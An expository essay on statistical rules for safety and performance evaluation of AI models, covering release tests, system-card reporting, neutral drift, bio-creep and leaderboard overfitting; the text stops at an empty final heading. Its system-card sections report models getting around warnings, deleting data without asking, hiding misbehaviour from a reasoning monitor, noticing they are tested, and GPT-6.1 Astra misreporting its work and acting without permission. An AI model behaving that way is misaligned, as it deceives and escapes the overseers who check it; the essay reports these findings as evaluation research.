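
In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety studies should reverse the usual priorities and treat a missed effect as worse than a false alarm. The effect they study is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm. They recommend at least 95% power for the smallest effect that would matter, lenient corrections when a study tests many hypotheses, and equivalence tests in place of claims of "no significant difference". Detecting a drop in a rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per model at 80% power and about 6,400 at 95%. The size of the effect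 matters much more, since detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes only about 390 prompts per model at 95% power.

A non-inferiority test instead passes the new variant only if the data rule out an increase in failure rate as large as the margin. The table compares the two rules for an older model that fails on 1% of prompts and a margin of 0.5 percentage points. It uses one-sided tests at the 5% level, separate prompts for each model and the normal approximation.

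| Release rule | Prompts per model | Chance of releasing an equally safe variant | Chance of releasing a variant that fails on 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless significantly worse | 1,000 | 95% | 74% |
| Release only if the data rule out a rise of 0.5 points | 1,000 | 30% | 5% |
| Release unless significantly worse | 4,900 | 95% | 28% |
| Release only if the data rule out a rise of 0.5 points | 4,900 | 80% | 5% |

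With 1,000 prompts, the first rule lets through three out of four variants that are 50% more harmful than the old model, and the second blocks 70% of variants that are just as safe as the old model. The second rule also gives the developer a reason to run longer tests, since shorter tests make release less likely.

The stricter rule can also cause harm. If it blocks a variant that is actually safer, users are left with a worse model until the variant passes. The problem grows with the number of tests. An equally safe variant with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 10,600 prompts per model for each test. Studies with human participants are slower still. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that repeating them too often could bring evaluation to a standstill. They suggest using cheaper benchmarks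 to forecast the results for minor versions, with human trials as spot checks.

Kaur shows how to make the trade-off explicit. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the developer initially thinks the two candidate failure rates equally likely. A test with no failures should then shift the odds by a factor of 100 before release, which takes 915 prompts for rates of 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 for rates a tenth as high. If earlier evidence already favours the lower rate by ten to one, the test only needs to shift the odds by a factor of 10, which takes 458 prompts for the first pair. The answer is only as reliable as the estimates of relative harm and starting odds. Developers can easily disagree about both, but they have to state their assumptions to use the formula.

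### What laboratories report

System cards, the safety reports that laboratories publish with new models, rarely give readers enough information to apply any of these rules. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly results for related prompts were correlated.

Even an exact count can be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and the card did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Users receive individual answers, so they would want to know the rate per answer.

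OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more detailed but treats uncertainty unevenly. It gives 95% intervals for one set of jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and describes a lower score on one image test as "not statistically significant". The text of its alignment section mostly compares single percentages, though some of the gaps are so large that they hardly need an interval. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried to get around warnings in 64% of test runs, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra.

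The card's most informative comparison involves much rarer behaviour. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. An automated monitor for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, flagged GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times and GPT-6 Astra 34 times. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's summary, describes this as "roughly half as many flags".

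If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a split at least as uneven as 73 to 34 would occur about once in 5,000 comparisons. The size of the improvement is less certain, with a 95% interval of 30% to 69% fewer flags if the two counts are treated as independent. In a test with 1,000 of these tasks, the older model would have had one or two flags and the newer probably none or one, too few to show the improvement.

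Apart from sampling noise, some of the fall in flags could come from missed cases. The monitor judged the models partly by reading their written reasoning, and the OpenAI card reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to reveal misbehaviour there. GPT-6 Astra also recognised more often that it was being tested, which could have reduced flags too, although the fall was slightly larger among tasks where neither model showed any sign of recognising a test.

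The card warns several times that finding no failures does not prove a model reliable. OpenAI tested an always-on agent based on GPT-6 Astra with 100 chains of attack, in which an attacking model kept refining a malicious email. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded. If every attempt counts as an independent trial, the rule of three puts the success rate below 0.11%. But each attempt built on the one before, so Kaur's advice would be to count the 100 chains instead, which puts the share of chains that succeed below 3%.

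### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model because of its results on safety tests. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help but had regressed in two areas. It was more often dishonest about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the paper that the model was not reliable enough to release safely. Ray (2026) reports the company's confirmation in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

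These accounts do not give the size of the regressions, the number of test cases or the rule that OpenAI applied. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a fixed standard, while "regressed" suggests a comparison with the previous model. The two can lead to different decisions, because a model can get worse and still meet a fixed standard, or improve and still fall short of it. The decision does show that OpenAI did not let the gain in capability make up for the losses in safety.

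OpenAI also accepted regressions in two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The OpenAI card's appendix on these models reports "modest regressions" in how safely they handled cybersecurity conversations. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.957, compared with 0.983 for its predecessor, and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.951, compared with 0.986. The shortfall from a perfect score of 1 became 2.5 times as large for Sol and 3.5 times as large for Luna. The card notes that refusals are only one layer of protection. The table of scores includes neither uncertainty intervals nor the number of conversations, so readers cannot tell how much of the change was noise.

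Some regressions are large enough that sample size hardly matters. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of OpenAI's next flagship model. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested the variant with the model's separate biological safety filters switched off. Earlier models had refused requests for help with evading screening with the filters off, but this one rarely did. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request.

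## What happens to changes too small to detect?

When no variant tests as beneficial, Valiant's rule picks at random from the neutral set, so a change too small to detect may be kept by chance. The current hypothesis may be one of dozens of candidates in that set, and others may have measured up to t worse. The resulting movement among neutral variants is called neutral drift. With a tolerance of 0.01, which is half a percentage point of accuracy, ten unlucky draws in a row could lower accuracy by five points without any one of them counting as harmful.

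### How neutral moves help

Neutral moves can take a hypothesis across a flat region, where every available change leaves the score almost the same. Suppose the target is x1x2x3 and the starting hypothesis requires 30 of 50 variables to be true. It outputs "true" in about one condition in a billion. Removing a variable raises that to two in a billion, a difference no feasible test could detect. If only measured gains were accepted, the hypothesis would not change. With neutral moves, variables can drop out until the hypothesis is short enough for further changes to have a detectable effect.

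Valiant makes this reliable by restricting the mutations. While a conjunction has more than q variables, the only available change is to remove one, so the choice of variable is random but the hypothesis can only get shorter. Removing one of k variables changes the response in one condition out of 2^k, so the early removals reduce performance very little. With q = 10, the whole phase reduces performance by at most 0.002 (0.1 percentage points of accuracy), however long the starting hypothesis was.

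Valiant suggested studying what happens when neutral mutations cannot survive, and *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* tested this in simulations with 1,000 experiences per generation and a tolerance of 0.01. A run succeeded if its performance rose above 0.95. Each setting had 30 runs under the normal rule and five without neutral moves. Runs without neutral moves stopped as soon as no variant measured as beneficial.

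| Target | Number of variables | Success with neutral moves | Success without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone conjunctions and disjunctions | 5 to 50 | 100% | 100% |
| General conjunctions, which allow "not" | 10 | 80% | 40% |
| General disjunctions, which allow "not" | 10 | 40% | 80% |
| Majority | 50 | 60% | 0% |

A disjunction is true when at least one of its variables is true, and a majority function is true when at least half of its variables are.

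The paper concludes that neutral mutations are essential and that removing them made both general classes do worse at ten variables. In the table, conjunctions did worse without them, but disjunctions did better. With five runs, 40% is two successes and 80% is four, so neither difference is statistically significant. The majority result is much stronger, since all 15 runs without neutral mutations at 20, 30 and 50 variables failed.

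The perfect scores for monotone functions are weak evidence that neutral moves don't matter. If a target and a starting hypothesis each contain about half of 20 variables, both conjunctions are nearly always false, so they already agree on 99.8% of conditions and the run succeeds with hardly any evolution. The stricter rule also didn't remove all neutral drift. A tolerance of 0.01 amounts to a net gain of five correct responses in 1,000. If two equally good hypotheses differ in correctness on 10% of conditions, 31% of the time one of them will score that much better than the other, so many useless changes would have survived as "beneficial".

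### Limiting the total loss

Valiant capped the tolerance so that evolution could not return to a convenient starting point in one large drop. However, a series of small neutral steps can add up to the same drop. Feldman's method of turning a query-based learner into an evolutionary process deliberately lowers performance this way until a fresh start no longer counts as harmful. With a tolerance of 0.01, a perfect hypothesis can decline to random guessing in 200 neutral steps of 0.005, one per generation.

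Kanade and colleagues call such falls "somewhat unnatural" and prove that every evolvable class can also evolve quasi-monotonically. This means that, with probability at least 1 − ε, performance never falls more than ε below that of the starting hypothesis at any point in the run. Their basic idea is to let an established hypothesis produce most of the responses and to use a small share, ε/2, for experiments. With ε = 0.1, the experiments affect 5% of responses and can lower performance by at most 0.1. Once the experiments identify a better hypothesis, it produces the other 95% of responses and the experiments start again.

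"Evolution with Drifting Targets" also addresses a separate problem, in which the ideal function changes over time. In the paper's general recipe, the tolerance t is half the guaranteed gain, and selection raises true performance by at least t/2 per generation until the hypothesis is close to ideal. If the ideal response changes in a share Δ of conditions each generation, performance can fall by at most 2Δ. The paper's limit on Δ is t/8, so drift lowers performance by at most t/4 per generation. This is less than the gain from selection, so performance still rises.

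For conjunctions with ε = 0.1, the tolerance is about 0.0006, and the ideal response can change in only about seven of every 100,000 conditions per generation. Every evolvable class can provably follow some moving target, though possibly one that moves much more slowly.

### Nearly neutral mutations in real populations

Population genetics had a theory of undetectable changes long before Valiant's model, but the noise in it comes from a different place. In a finite population, some individuals leave more offspring than others by luck, so a gene can spread or disappear whatever its effect. This is genetic drift. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, calculated the chance that a new mutation eventually spreads to every member:

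probability of fixation = 2s / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

Here N is the number of reproducing individuals and s is the selection coefficient, the gene's proportional advantage in reproduction. Each individual carries two copies of the gene, so a new mutation starts as one copy among 2N. If the mutation has no effect, its chance of fixation is 1/(2N). The table applies the formula to a population of 1,000, where 1/(2N) is 0.05%.

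| Selection coefficient | Chance of fixation | Compared with a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5% | 0.000000002% | 0.00000004 times |
| −0.05% | 0.016% | 0.31 times |
| −0.005% | 0.045% | 0.90 times |
| 0 | 0.050% | 1 |
| +0.005% | 0.055% | 1.10 times |
| +0.05% | 0.12% | 2.3 times |
| +0.5% | 1.0% | 20 times |

Harmful and helpful mutations have nearly the same chance of spreading when the magnitude of their selection coefficient, s, is well below roughly 1/(2N), where N is the population size, but their chances differ greatly when it is well above that. The effect of selection weakens smoothly as s shrinks, so there is no cutoff like Valiant's t. Even a large advantage doesn't guarantee that a mutation will spread. In a large population, the chance of fixation is about 2s, so a mutation with a 1% advantage still disappears about 98% of the time.

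The boundary also shrinks faster with population size than a test's tolerance does with the number of questions. Doubling the population halves 1/(2N), but halving the smallest difference a test can detect takes four times as many questions. A population in effect repeats the comparison every generation, so a small advantage adds up in proportion to the number of generations, while the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number.

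Tomoko Ohta, a population geneticist, extended Kimura's work into the nearly neutral theory, which emphasises mutations with effects close to this boundary. The theory predicts that small populations will accumulate more mildly harmful mutations than large ones. *Half a Century of Controversy* (Galtier, 2024) reviews the evidence. Biologists compare mutations that alter a protein with mutations in the same genes that do not. In both plants and animals, the ratio of the first kind to the second is higher in species that probably have small populations, as predicted. Galtier also concludes that the data refute an earlier claim that most observable changes are neutral.

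Lynch, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) apply the same reasoning to the limits of improvement. Under the drift-barrier hypothesis, they propose that selection makes DNA copying more accurate until genetic drift prevents further progress. Lynch (2012), in *The Population-genetic Environment*, puts the limit where the advantage of a lower mutation rate falls below 1/(2Ne). Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same influence.

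In support, *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* notes that mutation rates differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000 between vertebrates and single-celled relatives with far larger populations. It is less clear that the hypothesis explains differences among mammals. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* raises a stronger objection. It estimated the barrier for a range of organisms and found that every species examined had a mutation rate well above it, with the rate in baker's yeast more than 3,000 times the barrier. Galtier adds that the hypothesis generally fails to predict genome size. The mathematics of drift is secure, but that does not show that drift stopped a particular trait from improving.

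### Ten releases, each "no worse" than the last

Undetected changes also accumulate when developers update a model repeatedly. Suppose a company replaces its model ten times, and each release passes as no worse than the one before. If every release is truly one point worse, the tenth is ten points below the original. If the true changes are random, independent and zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, they partly cancel out. Their variances add up to 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so the total change has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points and is as likely to be a gain as a loss.

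Real changes may combine a steady trend with random variation. After k releases, an average change of μ per release adds up to kμ, while random changes with standard deviation σ typically add up to about σ√k. If the average loss is 0.1 points per release and the standard deviation is 0.5, the random part is five times as large as the steady part at the first release. The two are equal after 25 releases, and after that the steady loss is larger.

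A developer can overlook a steady loss in two ways. The first is low statistical power. On the 1,000-question test with 10% discordance, a significance test misses a one-point loss 83% of the time. The chance that it misses ten in a row is only 16%, but when a variant fails, the developer will try another. If the new variant comes from the same methods, it will probably have a similar loss and pass.

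Small losses can also add up when every test result is correct. A non-inferiority test with a two-point margin is supposed to pass a variant that is one point worse, so ten such releases in a row can lose ten points. Adding questions reduces the number of missed losses but makes these permitted losses more likely to pass.

Random changes can become a steady loss when a developer selects for a competing goal. Suppose a developer makes ten variants for each release and picks the cheapest to run. If savings and safety have a correlation of −0.3 among the variants, the cheapest will on average be 0.46 standard deviations less safe than a typical variant. If the standard deviation of safety is 0.5 points, the average loss is 0.23 points per release and 2.3 points after ten releases. This can happen without the developer intending it, and the loss in each release is far too small for the 1,000-question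 test to detect.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Medical researchers know this problem from drug trials. A trial sometimes only has to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and the new drug can then become the standard for the next trial. The gradual decline that can follow is called bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether it could also affect diagnostic software that companies update automatically. The US Food and Drug Administration had historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval, but in 2019 it proposed letting companies make updates under a plan agreed in advance.

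Feng and colleagues list several reasons why updates might steadily get worse. A manufacturer may want software that is cheaper, simpler or easier to interpret. It may repeatedly overfit its models to the training data. It may also have a financial motive to change the product for no other reason than that competitors find it harder to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

One simulation used a classifier that separates patients with a disease from those without it. Its sensitivity is the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one. The simulated manufacturer exploited this rule by proposing updates that were each 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which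 measure got worse. Every update was therefore acceptable compared with its predecessor, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower.

When the policy compared each proposal with the last approved version, it approved about nine updates on average. Specificity fell from 0.787 to 0.719 and sensitivity from 0.788 to 0.715. When it compared each proposal with the original version, it approved about one update, and both measures stayed near 0.78.

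These are averages over 50 simulated histories, with up to 200 proposals in each. Feng and colleagues designed the sequence to cause bio-creep, so it shows that a reasonable-looking rule can allow a large loss, but not how often real manufacturers incur one. The seven-point decline came mainly from losses the rule allowed, so a larger test at each step would not have prevented it.

### Comparing every release with a fixed reference

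Comparing each release with a fixed reference version limits the total loss, much as quasi-monotonic evolution does by comparing every later hypothesis with the starting one. It also makes a steady decline easier to detect. Suppose the original and current releases disagree on 25% of questions, while neighbouring releases disagree on 10%. On 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is then 1.6 points instead of 1.0. But after five one-point losses, the difference is five points, which a significance test has an 88% chance of detecting.

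The greater disagreement does make it harder to prove that a good release is acceptable. The developer needs about 1,550 questions at 10% discordance, and about 3,900 at 25%, to give an equally good variant an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin. The developer also has to keep the original model available to run. A stored score is a poor substitute because any later change to the prompt, scoring program or computing resources would look like a change in the model.

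Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. A variant a full two points below the reference has a 5% chance of passing, but if a developer submits 20 such variants and tests each on new questions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Feng and colleagues therefore designed a policy that allows an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in a window of 15 time points. Each new proposal uses up part of that allowance. The policy also compares each proposal with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first comparison it fails.

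A fixed reference becomes too lenient once the software has improved, and comparing with all earlier versions also solves this problem. In a second simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 time points and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy that used only the original version approved about 42 updates, including many of the declines, and ended with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.749. The stricter policy ended at 0.799. Comparing with the last approved version had worked very badly in the first simulation, but here it ended at 0.801. A developer can keep most of the benefit of a fixed reference by replacing it only when a new version has proved better, instead of whenever one has proved no worse. Feng and colleagues built a second policy on this rule, and it also performed well in both simulations.

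Stricter rules delay good updates. When the simulated manufacturer proposed large improvements every time, all the updating policies finished with a specificity of about 0.80, but their averages over the whole period differed. Average specificity was 0.790 when every update was approved, 0.770 when each was compared with the last version, and 0.753 when each was compared with all earlier versions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their two stricter policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. One solution they suggest is a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

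Fixed references and error budgets are unreliable if conditions change enough to alter how the models rank. In another simulation, each proposal was worse than the approved model on average but better at certain times. The strict policy approved some of these proposals because of their good periods and finished with a specificity of 0.632, while keeping the first model would have given 0.772. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the earlier safeguards control errors only if the data distribution stays the same, and it develops approval policies for data that shift. For a language model, such a shift could be a change in what users ask for. Comparison with an old reference version can still reveal a loss on the original kind of question, but measuring performance on the new kind requires testing both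 versions on new questions.

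## What goes wrong when one test set chooses among many variants?

The more variants a developer tests, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by luck, even if each variant gets new questions. A stricter threshold can allow for the number of comparisons. But developers usually reuse the same questions, and each result influences what they try next, so later variants gradually fit the quirks of that test set. Addressing this also requires new questions or a limit on what the developer learns from each result.

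### Many comparisons

Valiant's theorem has to allow for all p·g tests in a run of evolution, with p variants in each of g generations. The proof relies on the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the errors are independent. Valiant keeps this sum below half of ε, the failure probability allowed for the whole run:

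p · g · exp( −(dn/ε)² ) < ε/2

Here d is the constant in the definition of q. A suitable d works for every n and ε because p and g grow only as powers of n and 1/ε, while the exponential term shrinks much faster. In the earlier example with q = 3, the probability that a single test failed was at most about 10^(−14). The chance that any of a million such tests would fail is at most about one in 80 million.

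Developers can rarely collect that much data, so they have to raise the threshold instead. The Bonferroni correction does this using the same union bound. To keep the total risk of a false positive at 5%, it allows each of K comparisons a risk of 5% divided by K. The table assumes one-sided tests, and the last column uses the paired standard error of 1.0 point from the 1,000-question test.

| Comparisons | Chance of a false positive without correction | Corrected threshold, in standard errors | Corrected threshold, in points |
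|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.58 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.29 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 3.89 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 5.33 | 5.3 |

The threshold rises slowly because large errors are rare under a normal curve. Keeping 80% power for the same true gain takes about 3.6 times as many questions with a thousand comparisons as with one. The second column assumes independent comparisons. If all the variants are compared with the same current model, the comparisons share that model's error, and the correction is stricter than necessary.

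### The winner's curse

Picking the highest scorer also distorts the score itself. Suppose K variants are equally good, and each answers its own set of questions. Each measured score is the true performance plus σZ, where σ is the standard error and Z is a standard normal error. The variant with the largest error wins, so its score overstates its true performance by an average of

σ · m_K, where m_K is the expected maximum of Z₁, …, Z_K

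For two variants, the larger error equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. The average has an expected value of zero. The difference between the errors has a standard deviation of √2, so the expected distance is 2/√π, or 1.13, and m₂ is half that, or 0.56. For larger K, each error is below x with probability Φ(x), so all K errors are below x with probability Φ(x)^K. The expected value of the largest error under that distribution is 1.03 for four variants, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for a thousand.

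On 1,000 questions, with a standard error of 1.24 points, the highest-scoring of 16 equally good variants scores 2.2 points too high on average. Four times as many questions would halve that overstatement. The normal formula underestimates it for small tests. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) compared the formula with resampled scores from real candidates and found that it predicted about 60% of the overstatement at 16 test items and 96% at 1,024.

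Testing some variants less thoroughly than others makes the problem worse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of ten bidders for an item worth the same to all of them, one of whom estimates its value perfectly. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. A developer who tests one variant thoroughly and nine equally good ones on a few questions each will likewise tend to choose one of the nine.

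### When the errors are correlated

Variants that answer the same questions share some of their luck. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error consists of a shared part and a part of its own. The shared part moves all the scores together, so it does not affect which variant wins, and it averages zero. Only the separate parts contribute to the overstatement, which becomes

σ · √(1 − ρ) · m_K

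*Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026), a paper on medical prediction, shows that this is exact when all the correlations are equal. For variants with about 81% accuracy and 10% discordance, ρ is about 0.68, and the overstatement for the best of 16 falls from 2.2 points to 1.25. The winner will also appear to beat an equally good current model, tested on the same questions, by an average of 1.25 points.

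The measurements in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias* support using shared questions. For the same budget, shared questions produced less overstatement than separate ones in all 220 cases where the study could measure both reliably. In the median case, separate questions produced nearly five times as much overstatement.

Real differences between variants also reduce how much the chosen variant's score overstates its true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculated this overstatement for a choice among three options. It is 0.85 standard errors when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one standard error apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. The chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 92%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

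The highest scorer may still be the right choice even though its score is too high. The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again on a held-out set. A developer with no questions to spare can resample the existing ones, repeat the selection each time to estimate the overstatement, and subtract it from the winner's score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports that this correction removes most of the bias on language-model leaderboards. It checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half, with 200 random splits per benchmark.

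### How a reused test leaks its accidents

In Valiant's model, the current hypothesis and every variant are scored on new experiences in each generation, so a lucky score lasts only one generation. Variants within a generation could safely share a sample, because mutation produces them before the sample is drawn. The next generation needs a new sample because the Hoeffding bound covers a hypothesis fixed before its experiences are drawn. A hypothesis that survived because of a particular sample no longer meets that condition for that sample.

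As an extreme example, suppose coin tosses decide the answers to 1,000 true-or-false questions, so nobody can expect to score above 50%. If someone prepares 1,000 random lists of answers in advance and submits them all, the best list will score about 55% because of the winner's curse.

Now suppose the person uses the scores to build another list. They first reverse every answer in any list that scored below 50%, so each list now agrees with the answer key on about 51.3% of questions on average. A majority vote over the 1,000 lists combines these small advantages and scores about 79%, but the resulting list would be right only half the time on new questions. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated this attack and raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

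When k lists are fixed in advance, the best list's score overstates its true accuracy by an amount that grows with √(log k / n), where n is the number of questions. Under the voting attack, the overstatement grows with √(k/n), which is much larger when k is large.

Ordinary analysis can have a similar effect without any intention to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random features unrelated to the label. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The held-out score was inflated because the analyst had also used the held-out set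 to choose the features.

Reusing a test set can also bias the comparison against a new variant. If the current model was selected for its high score on the same questions, part of that score is luck that the new variant may not share. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that when an update to a model selected this way doesn't change its true performance, the expected measured gain on those questions is zero or negative. In the example with 16 variants, an equally good new variant with the same 10% discordance would score 1.25 points lower on average. When the update does change true performance, the bias can go in either direction.

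### The Ladder

Competition organisers have the same problem, because participants submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard scored on one hidden set of answers. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed showing a new score only when it is a clear improvement.

1. Choose a step size, η, and start with no best score.
2. Measure each submission's accuracy on the hidden set.
3. If it exceeds the participant's displayed best by more than η, display the new accuracy, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
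4. Otherwise, display the old best again.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so there can be only about 1/η displayed improvements. Everything a participant learns from the leaderboard consists of when those improvements came and how large they were. This limits the number of possible histories, and the union bound can cover every submission that might follow from any of them. With high probability, the displayed score stays close to the true accuracy of the participant's best submission so far. The error is at most on the order of

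( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

for k submissions and n questions. Because k appears only inside a logarithm, even a very large number of submissions does little harm. The cube root is expensive, though, since halving the error takes about eight times as many questions instead of four. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can have a worst-case error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), and left open whether a better algorithm could close the gap.

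The guarantee is too weak for most tests of AI models. With 1,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the theorem allows an error of more than 35 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of η. Zheng estimates that a precision of one percentage point requires about a million questions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

For practical use, Blum and Hardt suggest replacing η with one standard error of the paired difference from the previous best. They tested this version against the voting attack, using 4,000 random labels for the leaderboard and 8,000 for an independent check. When every score was displayed, as is usual, the leaderboard soon became badly wrong. With the Ladder, the error was no larger than luck would produce in the best of that many random submissions.

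They also used the Ladder to replay 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a real contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The rankings barely changed. In the top ten, two submissions swapped places on the final leaderboard and three changed places on the public one. The Ladder would therefore have done that contest little harm, but there was also little overfitting to prevent.

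Zheng showed how to exploit the practical version. A participant submits a list of answers, then repeatedly swaps one "true" with one "false". Each swap changes only two answers, so the paired standard error is very small, equivalent to about 1.4 answers. A swap that corrects both answers gains two, so it counts as an improvement and reveals both correct answers. A fixed η prevents this, but a participant with several accounts can still learn more than the guarantee assumes. The bound on the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts.

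### The Ladder's step and Valiant's tolerance

The step η and Valiant's tolerance t are both minimum measured gains. With new experiences, t only has to exceed the measurement noise, so it can shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, apart from logarithmic factors. The step η must also limit how often the hidden questions can influence later submissions, so the best η shrinks more slowly, in proportion to one over the cube root. For 1,000 questions, ignoring constants, these rates give about 3 points for t and 10 points for η.

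Valiant's guarantee does not hold if a developer adopts his threshold but keeps reusing the same questions. On a reused test, his rule would also leak more information than the Ladder, which gives the same response to every submission that fails to improve by η. Valiant's rule sorts those submissions into neutral and deleterious, so the surviving variants carry some information about the sample even when none has measurably improved.

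Dwork and colleagues offer another solution, a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. When the analyst asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, the algorithm computes it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. Otherwise, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and counts the query against a fixed limit. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the analyst overfits only a limited number of times. Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result in the random-data experiment, although with less cautious settings than the proof requires.

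### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A company can benefit from the winner's curse on Chatbot Arena by testing many variants in private and publishing only the best, even though the votes are new. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025, and the study found no private variants from academic laboratories.

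To see how much luck affected the scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each copy's 95% interval extends about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. Two identical models would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 could easily come from noise. The best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points above its true strength.

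The paper's own simulation suggests larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated scores vary. It estimates the effect at about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which is consistent with the winner's curse formula if the standard error is about 5 points. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

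LMArena is right that new votes reduce the effect of luck. If the site keeps the old votes, an equal number of new ones halves the overstatement. LMArena announced that when a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the site would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

Companies that test more variants can collect more of the site's prompts to train on, and new votes do not correct for that training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human voters.

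### Choosing the best prompt

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using two search methods and four budgets. They then compared ways of reporting the result on separate evaluation questions. The highest score on the shortlist was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. It matched the reference on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 109 of 176 cases. Their method, SIREN, which repeatedly chooses a prompt using half the questions and scores it on the other half, matched the reference in 167.

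These figures exaggerate the winner's curse. SIREN gives every shortlisted prompt some weight, and a prompt that scores ten points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight. The reference uses the same weights, so it is close to the average of the whole shortlist rather than the winner's true performance. Part of the gap therefore reflects real differences between the prompts, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

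Another method in the same study allows a fairer comparison by picking a single winner on one half of the questions, scoring it on the other half, and averaging over ten splits. The averaged scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the naive winner's in all four combinations of subject and search method, so luck probably accounts for a little under a point of the naive winner's score.

That is still enough to change a close decision. In one maths comparison, GLM-4 scored 25.5% with its default prompt. The best tuned prompt appeared to raise this to 25.7%, but its repeated held-out estimate was 24.5%.

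### Why reuse often does less harm than theory allows

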